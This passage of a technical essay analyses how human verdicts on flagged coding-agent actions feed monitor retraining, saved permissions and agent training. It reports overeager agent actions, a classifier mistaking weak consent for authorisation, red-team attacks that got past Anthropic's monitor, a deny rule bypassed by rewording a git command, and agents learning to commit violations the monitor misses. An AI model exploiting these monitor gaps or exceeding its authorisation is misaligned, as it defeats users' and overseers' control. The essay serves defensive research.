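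The system must also not be trained on its own decisions. Turcotte and colleagues removed 728,834 alerts from a dataset of about 1.2 million before training because the system had already closed them. If they had kept these alerts as examples of harmless ones, each version of the classifier would have been trained on the previous version's guesses as if they were facts. At Pinterest, Gao and colleagues let a retrained model go live only after it does better on the following month's data and then scores real traffic without acting on it.

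Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses such feedback loops. It requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for systems in listed fields, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The monitor of an ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk.

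### Correcting for noisy labels

If a developer knows how often reviewers make each kind of mistake, they can correct for those mistakes in training. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) credits Natarajan and colleagues with a simple 2013 method for doing this that works with any loss. A loss is the penalty that training assigns to a prediction, and it grows as the prediction gets further from the label.

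Write m for the share of harmful actions that reviewers wrongly dismiss and w for the share of harmless actions that they wrongly confirm. For a given prediction, let H be the loss if the action is harmful and S the loss if it is harmless. The corrected losses are:

Loss for a dismissal = ((1 − m)S − wH) / (1 − m − w)

Loss for a confirmation = ((1 − w)H − mS) / (1 − m − w)

The corrected loss, averaged over the reviewers' random mistakes, equals the loss on the true label. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) calls this property unbiasedness.

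In the running example, m is 25% and w is about 1.1%. Each confirmation then counts as 1.34 harmful examples minus 0.34 of a harmless one, to make up for the harmful actions that reviewers dismissed. Each dismissal counts as 1.015 harmless examples minus 0.015 of a harmful one. Over the whole log, these weighted examples add up to 60 harmful and 440 harmless actions, which are the true counts.

However, the method assumes that reviewers are equally likely to miss any harmful action. If they mostly miss branch deletions, the correction gets the total right but attributes too little of the harm to branch deletions and too much to other actions.

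| Kind of flagged action | Flags opened | Confirmed | Harmful, after correction | Actually harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch deletions on the server | 100 | 5 | 5.2 | 20 |
| Everything else | 400 | 45 | 54.8 | 40 |
| All opened flags | 500 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

The correction scales up the confirmations, but branch deletions have hardly any, so the monitor still learns to treat these deletions as about as safe as they appear in the uncorrected log. It also now overestimates the risk of everything else.

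Real labelling errors tend to depend on the case. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites a statistical test showing that label errors in Clothing1M, a real-world dataset, depend on the item. It adds that most correction methods assume errors don't depend on the item.

A developer could estimate separate error rates for each kind of action. If reviewers miss 75% of harmful branch deletions and never confirm a harmless one, each confirmed deletion counts four times, which gives the correct 20. To learn that 75%, someone has to suspect that reviewers are misjudging branch deletions, then re-examine a sample of the dismissed ones with better information, such as the user's full request. If reviewers dismissed every harmful deletion, m would be 100% and the formula would divide by zero. The developer would then need new verdicts, because reweighting can't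 recover a pattern that never appears in the labels.

### When a missing response counts as a dismissal

Developers may be tempted to enlarge the training set by treating flags that nobody acted on as dismissals. Researchers did something similar with warnings from FindBugs, a static analysis tool. They checked the code two years later. If a warning had disappeared, they assumed that a programmer had fixed a real problem, and if it was still there, they labelled it a false alarm. Classifiers trained on these labels seemed almost perfect.

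Kang, Aw and Lo (2022), in *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, found two causes. Some of the classifier's inputs measured how many nearby warnings were real, and these were calculated using the labels from two years later, including the one the classifier was supposed to predict. Most of the test warnings had also appeared in the training data. After Kang and colleagues fixed both problems, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.31, lower than the score from predicting that every warning was real.

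The same could happen with verdicts on agent actions. A user may approve nearly identical commands dozens of times in one project, and if some land in the training set and others in the test set, the monitor can score well by memorizing them. Testing on later sessions and removing near-duplicates gives a fairer result.

The labels were also poor. Kang and colleagues examined 1,357 warnings that had disappeared and judged that only about half had really been fixed. In many of the others, programmers had rewritten the code for unrelated reasons. Among warnings that remained, an average of 31% were on the projects' own lists of known false alarms, and programmers may never have looked at the rest. When the researchers waited four years instead of two, the share of warnings that counted as real rose from 40% to 54%.

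Even an explicit dismissal may not mean the warning was wrong. Hu and colleagues classified the reasons behind 446 suppressed warnings, many from student projects. False alarms accounted for 34% of the reasons. In another 27%, the programmers accepted that the warning was correct but decided not to act on it. *Quieting the Static* (2023) found suppressions in test code and automatically generated files, where a warning may be accurate but irrelevant. A monitor trained on such suppressions would learn to ignore problems that people don't care to fix, some of which may be harmful.

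When Kang and colleagues kept only the fixes they had confirmed by hand, the classifier's F1 score rose from 0.39 to about 0.6, but keeping only the confirmed false alarms made no improvement. Real problems were the rarer class, so each wrong label among them probably did more damage. Confirmations are also the rarer class in agent triage, which suggests that a developer with little time should double-check those first when precision is the concern. Checking only confirmations would still miss the 15 harmful actions among the dismissals.

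### Anthropic's 52 overeager actions

Verdicts can also change the monitor indirectly, if developers put them in a test set and keep whichever version scores best. Anthropic tested Claude Code's two-stage classifier on the 52 real overeager actions that employees had denied or that were flagged later. It also used 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

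| Classifier | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

At these rates, stage 1 alone would block about 8,500 harmless actions in the running example and miss 7 of the 100 harmful ones. Both stages together would block about 400 harmless actions and miss 17 harmful ones.

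The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It may also be too optimistic. Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune stage 1 and to decide what information the classifier should see, and a monitor usually does better on cases used to develop it. The set also leaves out any overeager action that an employee approved and nobody flagged later, and whatever misled the employee might mislead the classifier too.

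In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but mistook some sign of consent for authorisation. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Training on dismissed flags without including the user's instructions could make this worse, because the labels would reinforce that inference. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

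### Agreement with past approvals

OpenAI tested Codex's Auto-review partly on sandbox requests that its own employees had approved. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. They present this as a measure of usability, meaning how rarely the reviewer interrupts work, and it is a sensible one. It doesn't measure safety, because a reviewer that approved every request would score 100%.

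If a developer chooses between monitors by how often they agree with past dismissals, a safer monitor can score lower. The inattentive reviewers described earlier dismissed 961 of 1,000 flags, and 69 of the dismissed actions were harmful. A perfect monitor would block those 69 actions and so agree with only 93% of the dismissals. A monitor that never blocked anything would agree with all of them, so the developer would choose it over the perfect one.

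The disagreements are more informative than the score. When Auto-review denies something that an employee approved, either the denial is a false alarm or the employee made a mistake. This happens in only about 9 of every 1,000 approved requests, so a second person could look closely at each one.

Trębacz and colleagues measured safety on synthetic cases because real traffic inside OpenAI contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of attacks that tried to hijack the agent through text it read. On a harder benchmark of whole action sequences, it caught 96.1% of the sequences. A sequence counted as caught if Auto-review denied any action in it.

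Like planted cases, synthetic cases have labels that don't depend on a tired reviewer, but they cover only what their writers thought of. The results also depend on which actions count as dangerous. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering among the hijacking attacks, the catch rate fell from 99.3% to 90.2%. They say that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because the actions weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. Synthetic cases may also be easier than real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed three times as many real overeager actions as synthetic leaks, though the difference in the kind of harm could explain some of the gap.

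### The Apollo Research exercise

An outside group can supply cases that neither reviewers nor the developer would have found. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that got past auto mode's classifier, along with recommendations.

Anthropic then strengthened the classifier and, unlike in all the updates above, did so mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. If a monitor doesn't have data on whether an upload goes to a public or private repository, more verdicts on uploads won't improve it much.

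Apollo retested the classifier on the attacks it had shared with Anthropic and on others it had withheld. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The withheld attacks are the better test, because a developer can block known attacks one by one. On these, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old classifier missed 12% of the withheld attacks, the new one missed about 8%, which would mean that most of the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen.

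But the same people wrote both sets, so the held-out attacks may resemble the shared ones more than they resemble what another attacker would try. The attacks also stayed fixed, whereas an agent trained against a monitor can adapt to it. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything it expects from its model unprompted. It doesn't say how many more harmless actions the stronger classifier blocks, so part of the gain could come from blocking more actions of all kinds.

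## Using triage decisions to widen or narrow permissions

Updating a monitor doesn't stop it from inspecting actions, but a permission can let an action run before any person or model has looked at it. An approval can become a lasting permission in three ways: the user saves it as a rule, a model learns from it to predict what the user would approve, or a reviewing model reads it as context.

### From one approval to a lasting permission

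When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, which starts a project's tests, the user can approve once, approve and turn off future prompts for `npm test *`, approve and switch to auto mode, or refuse. The asterisk stands for any further text, so the second option permits more than the command shown. According to Anthropic's documentation, the saved rule applies to every future session in the same code repository. Permission to edit files lapses when the session ends.

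How much a rule permits depends on the command. `git push` uploads code to a server, but with other arguments it deletes a branch there or overwrites its history. A user who approves one branch deletion and then allows `git push *` has permitted uploads, deletions and overwrites on any branch.

A learned predictor uses earlier answers to estimate how the user would respond to a prompt, and skips the prompt when approval seems likely enough. It has no rule that the user can read.

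The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode rereads the user's messages at each check, so "don't push" blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. Claude Code doesn't save the restriction as a rule, though, and Anthropic warns that it may be lost if Claude Code drops the message while condensing a long conversation. The classifier can also read consent into a message that doesn't give it.

Claude Code can also draft lasting context from past activity. One command proposes a list of trusted hosts, storage buckets and services, based partly on the commands the agent ran in recent sessions. The user accepts or discards the whole draft and can edit it afterwards. If the agent had contacted a host without authorisation, that host could end up on the list unless the user spotted it.

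### How Hedwig learns when to ask

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a prototype coding agent that uses a developer's decisions to learn when to ask and when to go ahead. They presented it in May 2026, after surveying 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

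Hedwig handles each action as follows.

1. The agent proposes an action, such as changing a file.
2. Hedwig compares it with hard limits that the developer has set, such as "never write to files under config/prod/". Past approvals don't affect this step.
3. If no hard limit applies, a logistic regression gives the action a score between 0 and 1. It uses 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the code it could affect, whether it touches security, and how often the developer approved or denied similar actions.
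4. The score determines the outcome. In the demonstration, actions above 0.90 run silently and appear only in a summary. Actions between 0.20 and 0.90 also run, but Hedwig marks them for inspection afterwards. Below 0.20, it asks the developer.
5. After each decision by the developer, Hedwig adjusts the regression's weights and saves them for that repository.

Logistic regression computes the score from the features x₁ to x₁₃, a weight w for each feature, and a constant b:

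score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃))

Hedwig updates the weights by stochastic gradient descent, which in its standard form is:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η(y − score)xᵢ

Here y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, and η is the step size. An approval changes the weights very little if the score already predicted it, and more if it was surprising. In an example from Shukla and colleagues, five approvals on a minor file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file in later sessions. Three denials on a file that defines an interface for other programs make Hedwig more likely to ask about it.

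The middle band is surprisingly permissive. The regression is trained to predict approvals, so if its scores are accurate, a developer would refuse an action scoring 0.25 three times out of four, but Hedwig still runs it. That may be acceptable for an edit that version control can undo, but Hedwig doesn't yet factor in whether an action is reversible.

Hedwig also learns little from the actions it lets through, which is the problem of one-sided feedback again. If it doesn't prompt the developer, the developer makes no decision, and the weights change only if the developer notices a bad result and objects.

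The agent's confidence is another of the 13 features. Training on synthetic decisions increased the weight of this feature for all three simulated developers, and most for the permissive one. An agent that was confidently wrong about what the user wanted could therefore face fewer checks.

Some of the published weights are hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, an increase in a weight pushes towards automatic approval. Yet the weight on risky kinds of change rose by 0.24 for a cautious developer who refuses such changes, and fell by 0.33 for a permissive one. Elsewhere, the paper treats an increase in the same weight as a penalty. Either one of the explanations has the sign wrong or training moved this weight in the wrong direction.

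### The test of 11 operations

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 file-writing operations in total. They invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, wrote 20 decisions for each, and replayed them three times to train the regression. For comparison, they gave Claude Code written instructions describing the same two developers. A separate model then judged which operations each developer would want to review.

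| System and simulated developer | Times it asked | Necessary requests | Unnecessary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig, cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Claude Code, cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Hedwig, permissive | 4 | None needed | 4 |
| Claude Code, permissive | 0 | None needed | 0 |

Hedwig asked before acting more often with the cautious developer than with the permissive one, so the decision history changed its behaviour. Claude Code changed two function signatures (the inputs and outputs a function declares) without asking, although its instructions required it to ask.

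The test shows little beyond that. Each condition ran once, no real developer took part, and the tasks were routine. The comparison left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts and counted only the questions the model asked on its own. Shukla and colleagues call the evaluation illustrative. None of the 11 operations tested whether Hedwig would stop a harmful action that its developer habitually approved.

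That habit may be common. Hedwig infers that a developer wants fewer interruptions once their approval rate reaches 90%, and Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The two systems' prompts differ, but Hedwig's rule would classify a typical Claude Code user as wanting fewer interruptions, whether or not they read the prompts.

### Predicting a choice is different from predicting safety

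Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested whether a language model could predict people's permission decisions. Their 205 participants trained an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share with which tools. For a flight booking, for instance, a participant might choose whether it could share a passport number always, only this time, not this time, or never. The model then predicted each participant's "always" and "never" answers from their other answers and those of similar participants.

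The predictions were correct 85.1% of the time. Participants had granted 5,244 of the 7,563 permissions in the test, so a system that approved everything would have scored 69.3%. The model scored lower than that, at 66.9%, when it had none of a participant's earlier answers, and 77.7% when it had answers about one to four tasks.

The model was 94.4% accurate on its most confident predictions, but these covered only 25.9% of requests. A product that acted only on these predictions would still have to ask the user about the other three-quarters. Across all requests, the model granted about 350 (15.2%) of those that participants had refused. The test also excluded every "only this time" and "not this time" answer, which may have been the answers participants were least sure about.

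Perfect accuracy here would only mean that the model's predictions matched the user's decisions. A model that perfectly predicted the decisions of Anthropic's paid testers would have approved the same 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands that they did. Wu and colleagues found a similar tendency in their participants, 97% of whom shared unnecessary data at least once. When they wrongly believed a tool needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time.

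A user's first choice may not be the one they would make on reflection. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, collected 14,682 decisions about smartphone apps, such as whether a messaging app may read the user's contacts. A language model also made decisions for each participant, based on a short statement they wrote about their privacy preferences. When the two disagreed, participants saw the model's decision and its reasons, and in 49% of these cases they preferred the model's choice.

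Some participants may simply have deferred to the explanation. But the researchers had defined a correct answer for some requests, such as refusing access unrelated to the app's purpose, and on these the model was often safer than the user. Tailoring decisions to a user's stated preferences improved agreement for many people but could make the decisions less safe, because users tend to grant too much access. Groschupp and colleagues studied phone apps rather than agents, but a developer who measures a predictor only by its agreement with users would face the same trade-off.

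A safer design would estimate the user's preference and the risk of harm separately, and skip the prompt only when approval is likely and the risk is low. The risk estimate needs labels from a source other than the user's clicks, such as planted cases or careful audits.

### How broad saved rules have become

According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands. It says "5% allow any shell command outright" and another 43% have rules that amount to the same thing, such as one allowing anything that starts with `python`. Since Python can run any program, an agent with that permission could delete branches on a server without typing `git push`.

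It is unclear from the wording whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, 48% of users have effectively unrestricted shell access, which would be nearly everyone who has created a rule. If they are shares of users with rules, about 24% of all users have such access. Anthropic also reports that the share is growing by about 5 percentage points every 5 weeks, but doesn't specify which share.

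Sixty-two percent of users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This group probably overlaps with the first, so the two percentages can't be added. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

These numbers are evidence of broad permissions, but weaker evidence of how users arrived at them. Anthropic counts manually created rules separately from clicks on "don't ask again", so many users may have granted broad access in one step rather than through a series of small approvals. The share of users who have ever created a rule would also tend to rise over time even if nobody's rules became broader. To measure gradual loosening, Anthropic would have to follow the same users and record when each rule appeared, what it replaced and whether they removed it.

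### Five approvals in a row

Suppose a system creates a permission after a user approves the same kind of action five times in a row. If the action is harmful and the user's recall is r, the probability of five approvals is (1 − r)⁵, assuming independent errors. At the 13.6% recall of Anthropic's testers, this is 0.864⁵, or about 0.48. At the 75% recall in the running example, it is 0.25⁵, or about 0.001.

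The table shows what happens if the agent keeps requesting the harmful action. It also covers a looser system that counts five approvals in total and ignores any denials in between.

| Reviewer's recall | Chance that the first five requests all succeed | Average requests before five approvals in a row | Average requests before five approvals in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 0.77 | 6 | 5 |
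| 13.6% (testers overall) | 0.48 | 8 | 6 |
| 75% (running example) | 0.001 | 1,364 | 20 |

A careful reviewer almost never grants the permission by accident if a denial resets the count of approvals. If the system ignores denials, the same reviewer grants it after about 20 requests, despite refusing about 15 of them. A system that learns from approvals therefore has to give denials enough weight to cancel earlier approvals.

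Requiring more approvals is a poor substitute for careful review. If 8 of 100 kinds of action are harmful, and reviewers refuse 13.6% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, the five-approval rule would permit about 4 of the 8 harmful kinds and 79 of the 92 harmless ones. To reduce each harmful kind's chance of being permitted to 1%, the system would have to require 32 approvals in a row. Only 38% of the harmless kinds would then qualify, and users would have answered 32 prompts for each one.

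It is also optimistic to assume that a reviewer's errors are independent. A reviewer could have 75% recall by always catching three of four equally common kinds of harmful action and never catching the fourth. A kind chosen at random would then have a 25% chance of getting five approvals, rather than the 0.1% that independence implies. Asking the reviewer again doesn't help if they misunderstand the command in the same way each time or approve it out of habit.

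Even five correct approvals can lead to a bad permission. Suppose 20% of branch deletions go beyond what the user authorised, as among the opened flags in the previous section, and a perfect reviewer approves only the other 80%. The chance that the first five deletions are all legitimate is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If they are, the system permits branch deletions in general, and about one in five later deletions is a violation that nobody reviews. Each approval depended on what the user had asked for that time, but the system treated the five together as evidence that any branch deletion is acceptable.

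### Why permissions accumulate

When a permission is too narrow, the user gets a prompt every time the agent needs something outside it, which reminds them to widen it. An overly broad permission causes no prompts, so nothing reminds the user to narrow it, and old rules stay in place unless something goes visibly wrong.

The interface can reinforce this. Claude Code's prompt for `npm test` lets the user make an approval permanent but not a refusal. The user can explain a refusal to the agent in a comment, but must go elsewhere to write a lasting rule against the command. Some prompts are more balanced. When the agent first tries to read a file outside the project in auto mode, the user can allow or block all such reads from then on, or decide only on the current one. People do narrow permissions when they notice a mistake and have an easy way to respond. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants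 could answer "never", and 79% did so at least once when the assistant asked for unnecessary data, compared with 68% when it did not.

The risk can build up quickly. Suppose a user adds one rule a week and one rule in 20 permits something harmful, which is roughly the proportion that the five-approval system would produce with inattentive reviewers. After a year with no removals, the user has 52 rules. On average, between two and three of them are harmful, and the chance that at least one is harmful is 93%. If every rule expired after four weeks, only four would be in force at any time, and the chance that at least one was harmful would be 19%.

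This calculation overstates the benefit of expiry, because a user who still needs an expired rule will probably approve it again. Expiry mainly removes permissions that the user no longer needs.

### Normalised deviance and drift towards the limit

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process, which she called the normalisation of deviance, in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters on several flights, although the design did not allow for such damage. Engineers at NASA and its contractor analysed the damage and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Each safe return seemed to support that judgement, and they came to expect damage they had once considered an anomaly. In January 1986, a booster joint failed and seven astronauts died.

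If an agent keeps deleting branches without being asked, and colleagues restore them each time without much trouble, the security team triaging its actions may start to file the deletions as benign mistakes and eventually allow them. The team would then widen the agent's permissions because nothing serious has gone wrong so far, even though the next deleted branch might contain work that nobody can restore.

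Vaughan's account fits an individual user clicking through prompts less well. NASA's engineers examined the damage and argued about it, whereas a user who approves a command without reading it hasn't judged anything acceptable. The account also requires an original standard to depart from, but many users have no view on which shell commands an agent should run until it asks. A rule that lets the agent run a project's tests may not depart from any standard.

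Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a more general model in his 1997 article *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. He pictured work as bounded by three limits, past which the organisation loses too much money, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for easier methods, so everyday practice tends to move away from the first two limits and towards the third. Where several safeguards overlap, breaching one usually has no visible effect, so people may not know how close they are to an accident.

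This explanation fits permission prompts better because it doesn't require anyone to have examined the danger. Answering prompts takes effort, and saved rules reduce that effort. Users also have an incentive to be efficient. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review, though the teams that adopted it may already have been more productive. A sandbox, a backup or the agent's own good behaviour may also keep a broad rule from doing harm for months.

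Rasmussen described gradual movement, but a user can go from having to approve every command to having to approve none by changing one setting. The safety limit can also move. If a new model makes fewer unauthorised deletions, a user who grants it wider permissions may be responding sensibly to experience. Counting a user's permission rules can't distinguish drift from earned trust. A developer would have to audit a random sample of the actions that ran under those rules and see whether the share of harmful ones was rising or falling.

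### The case for fewer prompts

Strict approval requirements can backfire if they lead users to turn off approval altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 80 of its 290 incident reports to automatic approval. Some of the users in those reports had turned on a mode that skips every prompt because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. The reports don't show how often the same mode caused no trouble, so we can't use them to estimate its risk.

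Looser rules can be safer when strict ones lead users to turn off checks. Suppose a strict policy causes 25% of users to turn off checks, while a looser one keeps checks on for everyone but lets some actions through under saved rules. If harmful actions are spread evenly across users, and reviewers are equally attentive under both policies, the looser policy catches more harm as long as its saved rules cover less than 25% of harmful actions. A few rules for running tests would easily meet that condition, but a rule allowing any Python command might not.

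The 25% matches the share of Claude Code sessions that start with checks bypassed, but prompts may not be the reason in every case. Anthropic recommends bypassing checks only in isolated environments such as containers, and some users presumably follow that advice. One company, Gusto, did adopt auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass checks, according to Anthropic's announcement.

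Fewer prompts could also make the remaining ones more effective, since people may read five requests a day more carefully than fifty. In Yan's experiment, however, people who wrote their rules in advance blocked less overreach than those who decided on every action.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the trade-off between user fatigue and security. Saved approvals reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface". A sandbox can reduce prompts without widening access if someone configures it correctly. Screening each action by its risk is the only approach that could provide both low fatigue and high security, and the paper found no product that used it. Claude Code's auto mode arguably takes this approach, since it lets routine actions run and sends most others to a classifier.

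### Keeping permissions narrow

The remedies limit different things. The next table shows what could happen after a user approves deleting one old branch from a server, depending on what the approval creates. The outcomes shown are for an agent that writes its commands in the expected form.

| What the approval creates | Deleting another branch tomorrow | Overwriting the main branch tomorrow | Deleting another branch in three months |
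|---|---|---|---|
| One-time permission | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Permanent rule for `git push *` | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Permanent rule for branch deletions only | Runs | Asks | Runs |
| Rule for branch deletions that expires in 30 days | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| Permanent rule for `git push *`, with a fixed ban on overwriting | Runs | Blocked | Runs |
| Codex override | New review | New review | New review |

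AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guidance page for companies that deploy agents, recommends limiting each lasting permission to a specific command, argument pattern or resource, rather than covering every future operation of a given type. OpenAI similarly tells Codex users to allow `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests, rather than everything that starts with `python` or `curl`. If too many harmless actions need review, OpenAI suggests adjusting the sandbox so that they can run inside it, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

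A narrowly worded rule can still allow a wide range of actions. For example, a rule that allows `npm test` lets the agent run whatever the project's test script contains, and an agent that can edit the project's files can change that script. Anthropic acknowledges that a narrow rule can let a destructive argument through without the auto mode classifier checking it. The `classifyAllShell` setting sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier regardless of saved rules, which adds a short delay to each.

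**Expiry and revocation.** AWS recommends that higher-risk permissions either expire unless someone reconfirms them at set intervals, or never become lasting permissions. It also recommends that every permission be revocable and auditable. Hedwig lets a developer withdraw trust from one topic, such as interface changes, without erasing the rest of what it has learned. It then asks about every such change, regardless of past approvals. Claude Code lists all its rules in one place, with the file each comes from. But revocation depends on someone deciding to review the permissions, so regular expiry is better at removing ones that people have forgotten.

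Refusals need a clear scope too. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. Rejecting the approach should also rule out a script that does the same thing.

**Limits that approval can't lift.** Some actions are dangerous enough that no number of approvals should permit them. In Claude Code's auto mode, a user's explicit instruction can override an ordinary block, such as the one on force-pushing, but not a "hard deny" rule, such as the built-in one against leaking data. An employee's own exception can override a company's ordinary blocks, so the company needs a hard deny rule for any limit that has to hold for everyone.

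Claude Code also has separate deny rules, which match the text of a command and override even the most specific allow rule. Unlike hard deny rules, they apply even when the user bypasses permission prompts. But text matching works better for allowing commands than for blocking them. If the agent words a command in an unexpected way, an allow rule that fails to match leads to an extra prompt, while a deny rule that fails to match doesn't block the command. For example, Anthropic notes that a rule against `git push` doesn't stop `git -C . push`, another way to write the same command. Restrictions on the server, such as protecting the main branch, don't depend on how the command is worded.

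AWS adds that fixed logic should decide which actions need approval, with a language model's opinion as an optional input. If the model reads the same untrusted web pages as the agent, text on those pages could lead it to rate a dangerous action as low-risk. Hedwig's hard limits follow AWS's recommendation, but its learned score depends partly on the agent's stated confidence.

**Suspending broad rules.** When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as those allowing any Python command. This deals with many of the broad rules in Anthropic's June figures without users having to find and delete them. But Claude Code restores the rules when the user leaves auto mode, so switching to manual mode to supervise a delicate task more closely reactivates the `python` rule and lets the agent run any Python command without a prompt. The setup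 command that drafts trusted hosts also offers to permanently delete such rules and those that approve destructive commands.

**Approving one exact action.** The Codex override applies to a single retry of a denied action and creates no lasting permission. Codex records the user's approval in the conversation, where Auto-review sees it when checking the retry.

Five overrides for five branch deletions therefore leave the sixth subject to the same review as the first. A careless approval can still let one harmful action through, but it can't authorise the next one. However, a team with a legitimate need to delete old branches every week may have to override the same denial every week, and if that becomes tiresome, its members have a reason to switch to full access. For routine work like this, a narrow rule with an expiry date may be safer in practice than repeated overrides, provided the rule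 names the branches that the agent may delete.

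## Using triage decisions to train the agent

Unlike permissions, which restrict an agent from outside, training changes the agent itself. What it learns from triage decisions carries over to every session, including those where no monitor is running.

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer can use a confirmed violation in this process as:

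- a penalty, which lowers the agent's score. An agent that deletes a server branch without permission then earns less for the cleanup.
- half of a preference pair, which sets the violation against a better response to the same request, such as asking which branches to delete. Training then makes the better response more likely. A denied command and the safer alternative that the agent found afterwards would make a natural pair.
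- a reason to remove the example, so that the agent gets neither reward nor penalty for it.

Removing confirmed violations still leaves many others in the data. In the running example, it removes the 45 harmful actions that reviewers confirmed but leaves 55: the 15 they wrongly dismissed and the 40 that never got a verdict.

Rewarding dismissals is riskier. Suppose the agent gains 1 point when a reviewer dismisses a flag and loses 1 when a reviewer confirms it. With careful reviewers, who confirm three-quarters of the harmful actions they open, the agent loses an average of 0.5 points for each of those actions. With reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, the agent would gain an average of 0.73 points, and training would make dangerous commands more common.

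Some developers already turn people's reactions into rewards this way. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion tool that records a success when the user accepts a suggestion. It records a rejection if the user makes another edit or does nothing for ten seconds, though a user who does nothing may just be thinking.

### How large the penalty has to be

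A violation costs the agent something only if the monitor flags it, a reviewer opens the flag and the reviewer confirms it. The chance of detection, p, is therefore a product:

p = P(flagged) × P(reviewed, given a flag) × P(confirmed, given a review)

In the running example, this is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.45.

Let g be the extra reward that the agent gets from a violation compared with its best permitted alternative, and let L be the penalty for a confirmed violation. On average, the violation earns g − pL more than the alternative, so it stops paying when:

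L > g / p

At p = 0.45, the penalty has to be more than 2.2 times the gain. The agent doesn't have to calculate this, or even know that reviewers exist, because training reinforces whichever behaviour has earned more reward.

However, if the same kinds of action go unreviewed every time, few of the harmful actions in the example have a detection chance near 0.45.

| Harmful actions | Chance of detection | Penalty at which violations stop paying |
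|---|---|---|
| All 100, on average | 0.45 | 2.2g |
| The 60 that reviewers open | 0.75 | 1.3g |
| The 40 that never get a verdict | 0 | No penalty is large enough |
| All 100, with reviewers like Anthropic's testers | 0.08 | 12g |

A penalty of 2.5g would deter all 100 violations if each had a 45% chance of detection. If 60 had a 75% chance and 40 had none, the same penalty would deter only those 60.

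Reviewers' errors can create the same problem among the flags they open. In the earlier case where reviewers confirm 5 of 20 harmful branch deletions, their overall recall is still 75%, but each harmful deletion has only a 25% chance of being confirmed. A penalty of 2.5g then averages 0.63g per deletion, which is less than the agent gains, so the average net reward for these deletions is still positive.

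A developer could raise the penalty, but reviewers also confirm some harmless actions. The inattentive reviewers are assumed to confirm 3% of the harmless actions they open, so a penalty of 12g would reduce the agent's reward by an average of about 0.37g per harmless action opened. The agent might then stop taking useful actions that gain it less than that, or ask the user about everything.

### Confirmations can fall faster than violations

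Suppose the developer trains the agent with a penalty of 2.5g, and reviewers miss a random quarter of the harmful actions they open. The agent then no longer gains on average from the 60 violations that have a 75% chance of detection. Whether it still commits the other 40 depends on how the training generalises. The agent might stop only the kinds of violation that reviewers confirmed, or it might learn to stay within the user's instructions everywhere. It might also replace the old violations with kinds that the monitor doesn't flag.

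| Result of training | Harmful actions | Confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 50 |
| The agent stops all violations | 0 | About 6 |
| The agent stops only the kinds that reviewers saw | 40 | About 7 |
| The agent switches to kinds that the monitor doesn't flag | 100 | About 7 |

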